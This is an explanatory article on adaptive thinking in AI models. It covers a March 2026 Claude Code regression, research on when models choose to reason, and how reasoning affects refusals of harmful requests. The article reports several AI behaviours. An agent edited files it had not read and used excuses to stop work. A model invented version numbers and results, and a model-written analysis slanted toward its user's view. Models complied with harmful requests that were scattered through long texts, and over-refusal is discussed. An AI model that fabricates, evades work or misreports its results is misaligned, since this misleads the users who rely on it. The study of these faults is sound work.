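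A harder problem for the theory is that editing kept getting worse in March even though thinking did not get shorter. Between the first days of March and the weeks after 12 March, the median block of thinking stayed about the same length and, if anything, grew slightly. But the share of edits to unread files rose from about a quarter in the middle period to a third, and interruptions rose from 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls in mid-March to 11.4 at the end of the month. If the length of thinking controlled how carefully the agent worked, both should have leveled off. The bug may have contributed to the late rise in interruptions, since it began on 26 March and would have affected long sessions that Vanik left idle and then resumed.

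Vanik openly states that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis. It ends with a first-person note in the model's voice that expresses regret over its falling figures and includes a request to Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think". A model working for a frustrated customer is likely to produce an analysis that favors the customer's explanation, and the arithmetic was not checked carefully enough. The analysis emphasizes a script that blocked the agent from stopping whenever its message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "not caused by my changes". It reports that the script intervened 173 times from 8 to 25 March, but its category counts add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176.

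The script found nothing before 8 March, which proves little because Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which the agent had used it. A list built from March's failures would naturally fit March better than February. The list also matches some honest statements. An agent that reports a "known limitation" or an "existing bug" may be dodging work or describing a real problem.

Vanik blames secret rationing by Anthropic rather than self-allocation. Under Cherny's reply on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he wrote that the company was adjusting thinking on subscription plans according to how busy its servers were. As evidence, he said that the typical length of thinking varied more by hour of the day after Claude Code hid it. The hour with the longest typical thinking had 8.8 times the length of the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the figure for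 the highest hour, 1 a.m., is based on only 13 blocks of thinking, and the figure for the second highest on 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6, so the data are weak evidence that the variation increased.

In the same comment, Vanik wrote that the decline happened with effort at max and adaptive thinking turned off. If that was true throughout, the model wasn't choosing how much to think in his sessions, and his logs are not evidence about what happens when it does. He doesn't give dates for these settings, and they can't have been constant, because Anthropic removed the max level from Claude Code on 10 March and later brought it back. The published figures don't show which sessions used which settings.

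Even with these weaknesses, the change in editing is large, and an incomplete baseline is unlikely to explain all of it. Something made the agent edit more and inspect less, but the logs can't separate the effects of a new model, new instructions, a new way of allocating thinking and a much larger operation.

### Five transcripts at high effort

Cherny replied to the analysis on 6 April, the day it reached Hacker News under the title *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed what users saw but did not affect how much the model thought. He said adaptive thinking and the medium default would have affected thinking length. He defended adaptive thinking because letting the model decide how much to think tends, in his view, to work better than a fixed budget.

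Other users replied that they had the same trouble at high effort. One posted several session identifiers, and Cherny read five transcripts. All of that user's requests had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Cherny found that the turns where the model made up details contained no reasoning, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He attributed the errors to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and said his team was investigating with the people who work on the model.

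This is the closest thing in the episode to direct evidence about the model setting its own thinking. The effort level was the same in the good turns and the bad ones, and the model itself had skipped the thinking. The evidence also comes from someone at Anthropic who could see records that outsiders can't and had just defended the feature he was now criticizing.

The invented details were a version number for the payment service Stripe, the last characters of an identifier for a saved version of some code, and a list of software packages. The agent could not have worked these out by reasoning alone. It needed to look them up, which usually takes a single command, or say that it hadn't. When the model skipped the reasoning, it seems to have also skipped the step that would have identified these details as guesses.

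Still, five transcripts from one dissatisfied user are a small and unrepresentative sample. Cherny did not report how many turns had no reasoning and were fine, so we can't tell how much the pattern means. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model skipped reasoning on 80% of turns and that fabrication had nothing to do with reasoning. All three fabrications would fall on turns without reasoning about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the model skipped reasoning on only 20% of turns, the chance would be less than 1%, and the pattern would be strong evidence of a link.

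The comparison is also skewed because the model chose which turns to think about. It tends to skip thinking on questions that look easy, such as one about a version number, but language models also tend to invent answers to that kind of question. Anthropic had the transcripts and could have rerun those turns many times to separate the effect of skipping thinking from the effect of the question type, but Cherny doesn't mention such a test in the comment.

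As a stopgap, Cherny suggested a setting that turns adaptive thinking off and gives the model a fixed reasoning budget on every turn. The user tried it and soon reported similarly poor results. In one new session, the model corrected itself repeatedly before it found the answer. In another, it told the user how to check something, then invented the result without looking anything up. The user concluded that turning off adaptive thinking wasn't the solution, but another person in the discussion wrote that the setting had made a huge difference.

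Neither report is strong evidence, since both are impressions from a few hours of use. The failed attempt also took place before Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, and the user had been collecting session identifiers by resuming old sessions, the situation that triggered the bug. A model losing its earlier reasoning could have kept failing regardless of its thinking budget. The bug might also have contributed to the original five transcripts, although it removed reasoning from earlier turns and Cherny described turns that had produced no reasoning.

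### What Anthropic's explanation leaves out

Anthropic published the postmortem about seven weeks after the first of the changes it covers. An executive quoted by LeadDev called it constructive but noted the delay. In it, Anthropic attributes the trouble to the effort default, the bug and the length limit. It does not list adaptive thinking as a cause or mention Cherny's finding.

The postmortem's omission of adaptive thinking has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have investigated it and found that it worked as intended. Or Anthropic may have covered only things that went wrong in Claude Code after launch, which would exclude adaptive thinking because it had been part of Opus 4.6 since February. The second explanation fits the text somewhat better. All three listed causes are changes to the product built around the model, and Anthropic stresses that developers who used the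 model directly were unaffected.

The listed causes also don't explain Vanik's February figures. All three began on or after 4 March. By then, the agent's reads per edit had already dropped to about three, and its blocks of thinking had become two thirds shorter. Only the effort default overlaps with 8 to 23 March, and it would not have applied if he had set the effort to max himself. So either something else affected his work in February, or part of the apparent decline came from how he measured it.

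The postmortem is more useful as evidence of how hard such problems are to detect. Anthropic reports that its usual tests did not at first reproduce the problems users complained about, and that the bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. If a model skipped its checks on a small share of turns, and those turns looked easy, the same tests would probably have missed that too.

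Anthropic didn't say in its later statements what the investigation found. On 16 April, a week before the postmortem, it wrote that adaptive thinking had "improved meaningfully" in Opus 4.7, and in particular that the new model was less prone to overthinking. Cherny had described the opposite fault, too little reasoning on turns that needed it. Opus 4.7 dropped support for fixed thinking budgets, so people who moved to it lost the workaround he had recommended. They could still raise the effort level or ask for more thought in the prompt.

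Criticism of the feature continued after the launch. Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.7 Adaptive Thinking Criticism Spurs Fixes* (2026) summarizes a 17 April post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He complained that Opus 4.7 often treated work outside mathematics and programming as needing little effort, and gave worse answers as a result.

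## Can a model tell which questions need more thought?

Mollick's complaint about Opus 4.7 concerns a judgment the model makes before it starts working on an answer. A model that sets its own reasoning effort must predict how much reasoning would improve its answer, using only the question and whatever it computed while reading it. If the prediction is too low, the model never starts the reasoning in which it would check its work, even if it has good checking habits.

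### What the model has to forecast

Whether a question needs more thought depends on the gain from thinking, which is the chance of a right answer with reasoning minus the chance without it. A question's difficulty and appearance are poor guides to this gain, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Question | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
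| Hard problem within the model's reach | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Problem beyond the model | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Trick question that looks simple | 30% | 80% | 50 points |

A model that allocated thinking by difficulty would think most about the problem beyond its ability and gain almost nothing. If it instead judged by how hard each question looked, it would not stop to think about the trick question, where thinking helps as much as it does on the hard problem.

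*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports much the same pattern on puzzles of adjustable size. Models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium ones, and both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. Those models are old now, so the sizes at which reasoning helps have probably changed.

Difficulty forecasts can also mislead a model that has already started reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the current answer is right from the chance that the final answer will be right if the model continues. Two attempts might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the first's current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the second's has a 25% chance. The first should stop and the second should continue, but a forecast of final success gives both the same score.

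The forecast must also take little compute. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning and then reported the result as a prediction. A model that did this when deciding whether to think would save no compute. Every model overestimated its success, and a model that underestimates its error rate also underestimates the value of checking its work.

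Agents seem better at predicting which tasks they will complete than at judging how a particular attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small Qwen2.5 model on simulated household chores, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The agent's confidence in the first few steps scored 0.825 at separating tasks it tended to complete from those it tended to fail. On repeated runs of the same task, its confidence over all steps scored only 0.651 at separating successful runs from failed ones, while counting the run's steps scored 0.750.

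Reviewing finished work may not help either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents' forecasts before starting a task separated success from failure better than their ordinary reviews afterward.

### Two meanings of underthinking

Researchers use "underthinking" for two faults. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to reasoning that is abnormally short, or missing, when the task needs it. This is the fault that results when a model underestimates how much thought a question needs. Other researchers use the word for a model that keeps switching between ideas without finishing any of them, which can happen even when the model writes a lot.

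The thought-switching sense comes from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied two early open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Another model split each response into "thoughts" wherever the approach actually changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". On average, wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often.

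Frequent switching could simply mean that the model had no good idea to pursue. To find out, two further models judged whether each thought would have led to the right answer if continued. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one such thought. Wang and colleagues then defined an underthinking score for each wrong response:

score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ total tokens).

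If no thought was correct, the score is zero. In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first correct thought ended at token 411, so about 95% of the tokens came after it and the score is about 0.95. On AIME 2024, the average score was 0.65 for QwQ and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1.

The judges' errors make the 70% figure less reliable. In a test, they approved about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If these errors were independent, the judges would have a 70% chance of approving at least one of six incorrect thoughts in a response.

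The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues discouraged models from switching approaches. Without retraining the models, they lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach during the first 600 tokens of each thought.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | With switching discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% |
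| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, though only slightly for the strongest model. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%. Yu and colleagues also penalized "alternatively", which they counted as reflection, so some of the benefit they attributed to less checking may have come from less switching between ideas.

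A fixed penalty discourages good switches along with bad ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to intervene only when the model dropped a promising idea. When the model switched, a separate model scored the abandoned thought. If the score was high, the system returned to that thought and inserted a prompt to explore it further. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, and four other models gained between 10 and 23 points. On the easier MATH-500, gains were two points or less.

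These gains are probably less certain than they appear. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged results over 32 attempts per problem, but every SmartSwitch score on the two AIME sets equals a whole number of problems out of 30, as a single attempt would give. If they used only one attempt, QwQ's ten-point gain is just three more problems solved. Their measure of underthinking counts all thoughts shorter than a set length, including bad ideas that the model was right to drop quickly.

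Fixing thought-switching does little for a model that never starts to think. The relevant evidence for that problem is how models distribute their reasoning across questions.

### Does reasoning length follow difficulty?

A model can tell, to some extent, which questions need more thought. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer many mathematics questions ten times each. One of the models, DeepScaleR, averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models always got right. It averaged 2,833 on questions that only it always got right, which were presumably a little harder.

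The pattern did not hold on hard questions. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that neither model ever solved, fewer than the 6,646 it averaged on questions that only it ever solved. The other model used more tokens on the questions neither solved than on those only it solved. Su and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as underthinking, but using fewer tokens may be the right choice on a question the model can't solve.

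Wrong answers were much longer than right ones, at over 6,000 tokens on MATH compared with fewer than 3,000. This is partly because of the 8,000-token limit, since responses that reached it were very long and usually hadn't arrived at an answer. When the ten responses to the same question were compared, which removes differences in difficulty, accuracy peaked somewhere between the shortest response and the fourth shortest. This doesn't prove that brevity helps, because a model that goes wrong early may write more as it tries to recover.

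Larger models also distribute effort crudely. *Think How to Think* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length with a similar one that doesn't. The reasoning model's responses were about four times as long on both easy and hard mathematics, but its accuracy gain was 5.3% on the easy set and 22.4% on the hard one. This result fits Sun and colleagues' description of effort levels as a fixed multiplier.

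*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that, across six open models, an average of 64.3% of thinking tokens came after accuracy had reached its measured peak. But the researchers located each peak in hindsight, using measurements that a model doesn't have while it is reasoning.

Comparisons with people are more encouraging. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used questions about which explanation best fits some facts. After correcting for question length, the researchers found that models tended to reason longer on questions that took people longer, with a clear correlation for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

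Models may have usable information about a problem's complexity before they write anything. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found such information early in a model's internal computation. It also cites a finding that reasoning length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, more than how much computation it requires. If that holds generally, an unusual question in familiar wording could easily get too little thought.

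### Letting the model pick its effort level

Sun and colleagues tested the forecast directly in October 2026. They showed a model each task's description and the available effort levels, and told it to choose the lowest level that would let it succeed. The model could not attempt the task first or explain its choice. They then looked up how the model had done on that task at the chosen level.

This "self-routing" had no consistent advantage over picking effort levels at random, in success or in cost. The comparison on Terminal-Bench covered seven models. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks whether it chose the levels itself or they were picked at random, and its own choices cost 3.1% less.

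Sun and colleagues also compared self-routing with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows every result in advance. For each task, it picks the cheapest level that succeeded, or the cheapest level if none did. They show the oracle's results only in charts, but the other numbers they report give a minimum for its result with Kimi K3.

| How Kimi K3's level was chosen | Tasks solved on the original SWE-Bench Pro |
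|---|---|
| Always low | 65.9% |
| Always high | 79.5% |
| Always max | 93.2% |
| At random | 79.5% |
| By the model | 79.5% |
| By the oracle | At least 93.2% |

The oracle solves every task that any effort level solved, so it can't do worse than the best single level. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and another five only at extra high, so the oracle would solve at least 81.

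Some of that advantage comes from luck that no forecast could predict. Each agent ran each task once per level, and the oracle chose a level for each task after seeing which runs succeeded. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each task at either of two levels, the oracle would score 75% on average, even though neither level was better.

Self-routing also differs from what a model does in normal use. In the experiment, the model was asked to choose a level explicitly, with little reasoning, and the wording favored low effort. A model with adaptive thinking has learned through training when to start reasoning, and it may be better at this than at naming a level. The small model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained reserved its brief modes for easier problems. Still, the self-routing result suggests that asking a model how much effort a task needs is a poor way to set the level.

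### Training the forecast

Some researchers train a model to predict how much thinking would help with a question. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router, a separate model that sends a question to a thinking mode only if the predicted net benefit exceeds a threshold. Its developers trained it to predict this benefit by running questions with and without thinking and comparing accuracy and token use. The router predicts the benefit directly, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of difficulty.

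Training the model to make the choice can also work, but results depend on the method. *When2Think* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.0% to 56.0% while token use fell by 27.9%. Two earlier methods also saved tokens on this test but lowered accuracy, AdaptThink by 1.3 points and LC-R1 by 10.0, apparently because they cut reasoning that the harder problems needed. AdaptThink's loss is too small to mean much, since the test has only 30 problems.

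*AdaThinking-E* (2026) gives an example of misallocated thinking in R-4B, a model that answers questions about images. R-4B thought on 82% of questions about scientific charts but only 33% of questions that required reasoning about text in images. The researchers' own model thought on 27% of the chart questions and 62% of the text questions. It matched R-4B on the charts and did 4.3% better on the text, which the researchers attribute to R-4B skipping thinking too often. That explanation is uncertain because the two models differ in other ways. Comparing the researchers' model with itself is cleaner. On the text questions, it scored 26.5% when it chose whether to think and 26.1% when it was made to think every time, so skipping did no measurable harm.

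### Questions that look easy

A model is most likely to misjudge how much thought a question needs when the question looks simple but isn't. A well-known example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to get your car washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces this question to a Mastodon post. The person who posted it tried four AI assistants, and all of them said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

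*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined why by measuring how likely seven models were to answer "walk" or "drive" immediately, without reasoning first. Six preferred "walk" in all six wordings of the question. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. Changing or hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The models were evidently responding more to the short distance than to the need for the car. A model is likely to give these answers if it skips thinking, but the experiment doesn't show how often thinking would correct them.

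*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of 1,145 everyday requests that are physically impossible or otherwise can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A good response identifies the problem and doesn't produce a plan. The table gives results for six of the twelve models.

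| Model | Identified the problem and declined | Answered with no objection | Noticed the problem but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 41.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had fooled a strong model. But the models often had the knowledge they needed. The researchers retested four models on requests where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. Each model got more than 90% of these right when the researchers pointed out the problem or asked about the underlying fact on its own.

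More thinking may not be enough to catch a false premise. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still answered well over half of the requests without objecting. Arena, a site that compares AI models, found that more reasoning tokens did not reliably help models reject nonsensical questions. In several model families, turning reasoning on made models worse at this. Arena suggests that training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so extra reasoning goes into building an answer.

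*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar failure in four models that can run with thinking on or off. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones. Questioning the premise is the useful step in such cases and may take only a sentence, but a model can write thousands of tokens without doing it.

A half-remembered fact presents a different problem, because nothing about the question suggests difficulty. When a model is asked for the current version number of a software package, both the question and the answer are short. Reasoning can't supply the number, but it can lead the model to recognize that it is guessing and look the number up. The version number that Claude Code invented is an example.

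### Do models think least where confident errors are likely?

This is a reasonable suspicion, but no experiment described here measured it. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the trap produced wrong answers but not how long models reasoned, and the car-wash experiment removed reasoning altogether. The suspicion is an inference from three facts: Anthropic says Claude may skip thinking on questions that look simple, some of these questions produce frequent errors, and in the few transcripts that Cherny read, the invented details appeared where reasoning was absent.

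In mathematics, by contrast, wrong answers come with more reasoning than right ones. The survey on trustworthiness also reports that models tend to overthink questions that are unanswerable or have false premises, sometimes in endless loops. The two patterns may apply to different questions. If a problem lacks a necessary number, the model can't finish it and keeps searching, but it can work through a calculation about carrying water in a slotted spoon without getting stuck.

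Early confidence can also weaken a model's reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 100 attempts at arithmetic puzzles. When the model was confident from the start, 37.3% of attempts had flaws such as skipped steps, compared with 11.8% when its confidence grew gradually. The second group had only 17 attempts, two of them flawed, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a model can think at length without testing an answer it settled on early.

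A user could not easily tell from how sure a model sounds whether it has thought too little about a question. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship between the length of models' reasoning and their stated confidence.

A direct test would use matched pairs of questions. For example, the car-wash question could be paired with one about whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop the same distance away, where walking is fine. If a model skipped thinking equally often on both but made far more mistakes about the car wash, its forecast of how much thought a question needs would be based on how the question looks. The test would not require changing the effort level, so the result would reflect the model's own choice.

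### Newer models

Newer models fall for fewer of these traps. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Opus 4.7 did about ten points better than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 about four points better than GPT-5.4. Both newer models answered without objection less often, but they noticed the problem and complied anyway about as often as their predecessors. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that Claude models began rejecting more than 70% of nonsensical prompts in late 2025, whereas earlier models from every company had accepted at least half. Claude models have also become less overconfident about programming tasks from one version to the next, but the GPT and Llama models in the same experiment showed no such trend.

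None of these results shows that newer models are better at deciding when to think. They might give better answers without thinking, which would make a poor forecast of which questions need thought less harmful. Opus 4.7 was the best of the twelve models at rejecting impossible requests, but it is also the model Mollick complained about. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi praised the model overall but wrote that its adaptive thinking "still needs some work".

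## Does less thinking weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests?

When a model wrongly treats a question as easy, the user usually just gets a bad answer, but if the question is a disguised request for help with a crime, other people may get hurt. Many researchers expect reasoning to reduce this danger, because working through a request in writing gives the model a chance to notice that the request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) point out in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that several prominent safety methods rest on this idea. If the idea is right, a model that skips thinking should help with harmful requests more often.

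### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Both error rates matter, because a model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request but would be useless. For example, Anthropic reports that in computer security tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more requests that it should have helped with.

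Thinking could affect these rates in two ways. It might help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would lower both rates. Or it might only make the model more or less cautious, which would lower one rate and raise the other. Expecting reasoning to make models safer means assuming the first effect.

### A decision that comes before the reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They chose difficult sets of harmful prompts because the models refused nearly everything in the standard sets. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

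The researchers first tested how early a refusal can be predicted. They trained a probe, a simple statistical program, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the model's internal state (the numbers it has computed) at the first token of its reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if you pick one prompt the model refused and one it answered, the probe gives the refused prompt the higher score 90% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The first word of the reasoning was a far worse predictor, so the information was in the internal state rather than the text.

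This signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. The models had apparently made much of the decision by the time they had processed the whole prompt.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that a predictable decision isn't necessarily a bad one. Some requests are so clear that they need no thought. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliances equal weight, was also only between 76% and 88%, so reasoning could still have decided a fair number of cases.

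To see when the outcome stops changing, the researchers collected eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each trace at several points, and generated eight final answers from each cut. After 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers already tended to agree. The disagreement score would average 0.875 if every answer were a coin toss, but it was below 0.2 for all four models. A score of 0.2 corresponds to roughly 94% of the answers from each cut agreeing.

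This measure compares the eight answers with one another. If the model answered straight after the cut, the answers could agree even if the full reasoning would have led to a different decision. A separate comparison of answers with and without thinking is more informative. The researchers generated 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals. The result was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

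The remaining prompts did not show a general improvement. The error rates below are for the models with thinking on.

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Tendency when thinking was turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | Toward compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | Toward compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Toward compliance |
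| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | Toward refusal |

Three models became more willing to help with everything, and GPT-OSS-20B became less willing. No model improved on both error rates. A looser measure, which counted any shift in the share of refusals, led to the same conclusion.

The models rarely deliberated, though their reasoning often looked as if they did. Three larger models labeled each sentence of the reasoning on 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once, but 71% to 92% of those changes had no statistically significant effect on the final decision, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the possible answers already agreed. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, so some of the deliberation was real.

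### Reminding a model to think about safety

Ri and colleagues tried three methods of inserting safety text into the reasoning, which might prompt models that seldom deliberate about harm to do so. With the most effective method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reasoning also changed direction less often. The added text seems to have made the model more cautious, but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

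Whether the reminder is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests like the ones in the test, and 100 of them are harmful. The reminder would prevent about 40 harmful answers and cause about 2,760 more refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 70 for each harmful answer prevented. A company might accept that for requests about instructions that could kill many people, but on most subjects so many refusals would drive users away.

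Other experiments on small models suggest that thinking can reduce safety. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B was less safe with thinking on. On questions about deception, its safety score was 0.71 with thinking and 0.90 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. This agrees with the first row of the table, but the safety score doesn't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests without thinking.

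Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were unsafe only when reasoning was on. They therefore trained models to make the safety decision before reasoning began. On one set of 313 harmful prompts, the smallest model failed to refuse 66.0% before this training and 5.4% after. So a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to refuse, at least for the harmful requests in such tests.

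### Harm that a model has to piece together

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) spread the meaning of each of 100 harmful requests across a text, so that no single passage stated it. They then used a neutral question to get the model to combine the information. For comparison, they also put the complete request into the text in plain words. They tested 15 models on this material alone and with it scattered through books of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

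When the text stated the request outright, the models gave safe responses 100% of the time with no added text and 95% of the time at 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the request, those averages fell to 55% and 42%. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which meant the response fulfilled the harmful aim, counted as unsafe, so partial help counted as safe.

The researchers built harmless versions of the same puzzles, and GPT-oss-20b worked out the aim in 95% to 100% of them, so the models did not fail simply because they lost track of the text. In the hardest kind of puzzle at 64,000 tokens, it solved every harmless version but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones.

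Fu and colleagues then varied the effort level of GPT-oss-120b. The table shows the share of safe responses when the model had to infer the request's aim.

| Length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Safety also rose with effort at 16,000 tokens. In the short texts, nearly all of the gain came from moving to medium effort. In the longest texts, moving from medium to high effort improved safety almost as much as moving to medium had, though more than a third of responses were still unsafe.

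The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b gives some idea of why. Fu and colleagues sorted its responses at 16,000 tokens by what went wrong.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning (characters) | Safe | Did not recognize the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

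At low effort, the model wrote about two or three sentences of reasoning and usually combined the pieces without recognizing that the result was harmful. With more effort, it recognized the harm far more often, and it also seems to have refused more often when it did. Assuming the model had noticed the harm in every case where it responded safely, it refused in about a quarter of the cases it noticed at low effort and almost nine tenths at high effort. These are observations of written reasoning, so they don't establish that better recognition caused the refusals.

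The effort experiment has no matching figures for over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B's success on the harmless puzzles suggests that it wasn't refusing indiscriminately in its standard configuration, but the researchers didn't repeat that test at low and high effort. GPT-OSS-20B was also the one model that became more prone to refuse in general when Ri and colleagues turned thinking on, so some of the gain from higher effort could come from the same general increase in refusals.

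### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic published both error rates, with thinking on and off, in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on abilities and risks released with the model. The standard test covered seven languages. A harder, English-only test used 70,000 harmful prompts whose purpose was better hidden and 70,000 harmless prompts with elaborate justifications that might arouse suspicion. Each entry below gives the error rate with thinking off, then on.

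| Model | Harmful responses, standard test | Over-refusals, standard test | Harmful responses, harder test | Over-refusals, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.47% → 0.26% | 0.80% → 0.56% | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43% → 0.18% | 0.74% → 0.93% | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.95% → 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% → 1.47% | 0.10% → 0.07% | 1.56% → 1.65% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% → 1.05% | 0.33% → 0.20% | 0.95% → 1.81% | 7.15% → 4.87% |

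Thinking lowered both of Opus 4.6's error rates in both tests, which it did for none of the four open-weight models. So thinking can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But on the harder test, thinking almost doubled the smaller Haiku 4.5's harmful responses while reducing its over-refusals, much as it made three of the open-weight models more compliant.

The effects on Opus 4.6 are also tiny. With thinking off, it gave about two more harmful responses per thousand harmful requests on the standard test, though that might still matter to a company with millions of users.

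Anthropic's later system cards make it harder to compare results with thinking on and off. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 averages the two for developer access. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results only with thinking on, because Anthropic doesn't offer the model without it.

The Fable 5.1 results show that instructions can greatly reduce harmful responses even when thinking is on. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused no harmless ones. In the Claude app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, those rates were 0.47% and 0.34%. Thinking changed Opus 4.6's rate of harmful responses far less, though the comparison is between different models and test prompts.

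More thinking might not have prevented many of the failures that occurred without a system prompt. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Typically, the model refused the explicit request, then gave related practical details. It had at least partly recognized the problem but still revealed more than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic says it grades this test strictly and that many of the responses it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use.

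### Does it depend on how plain the harm is?

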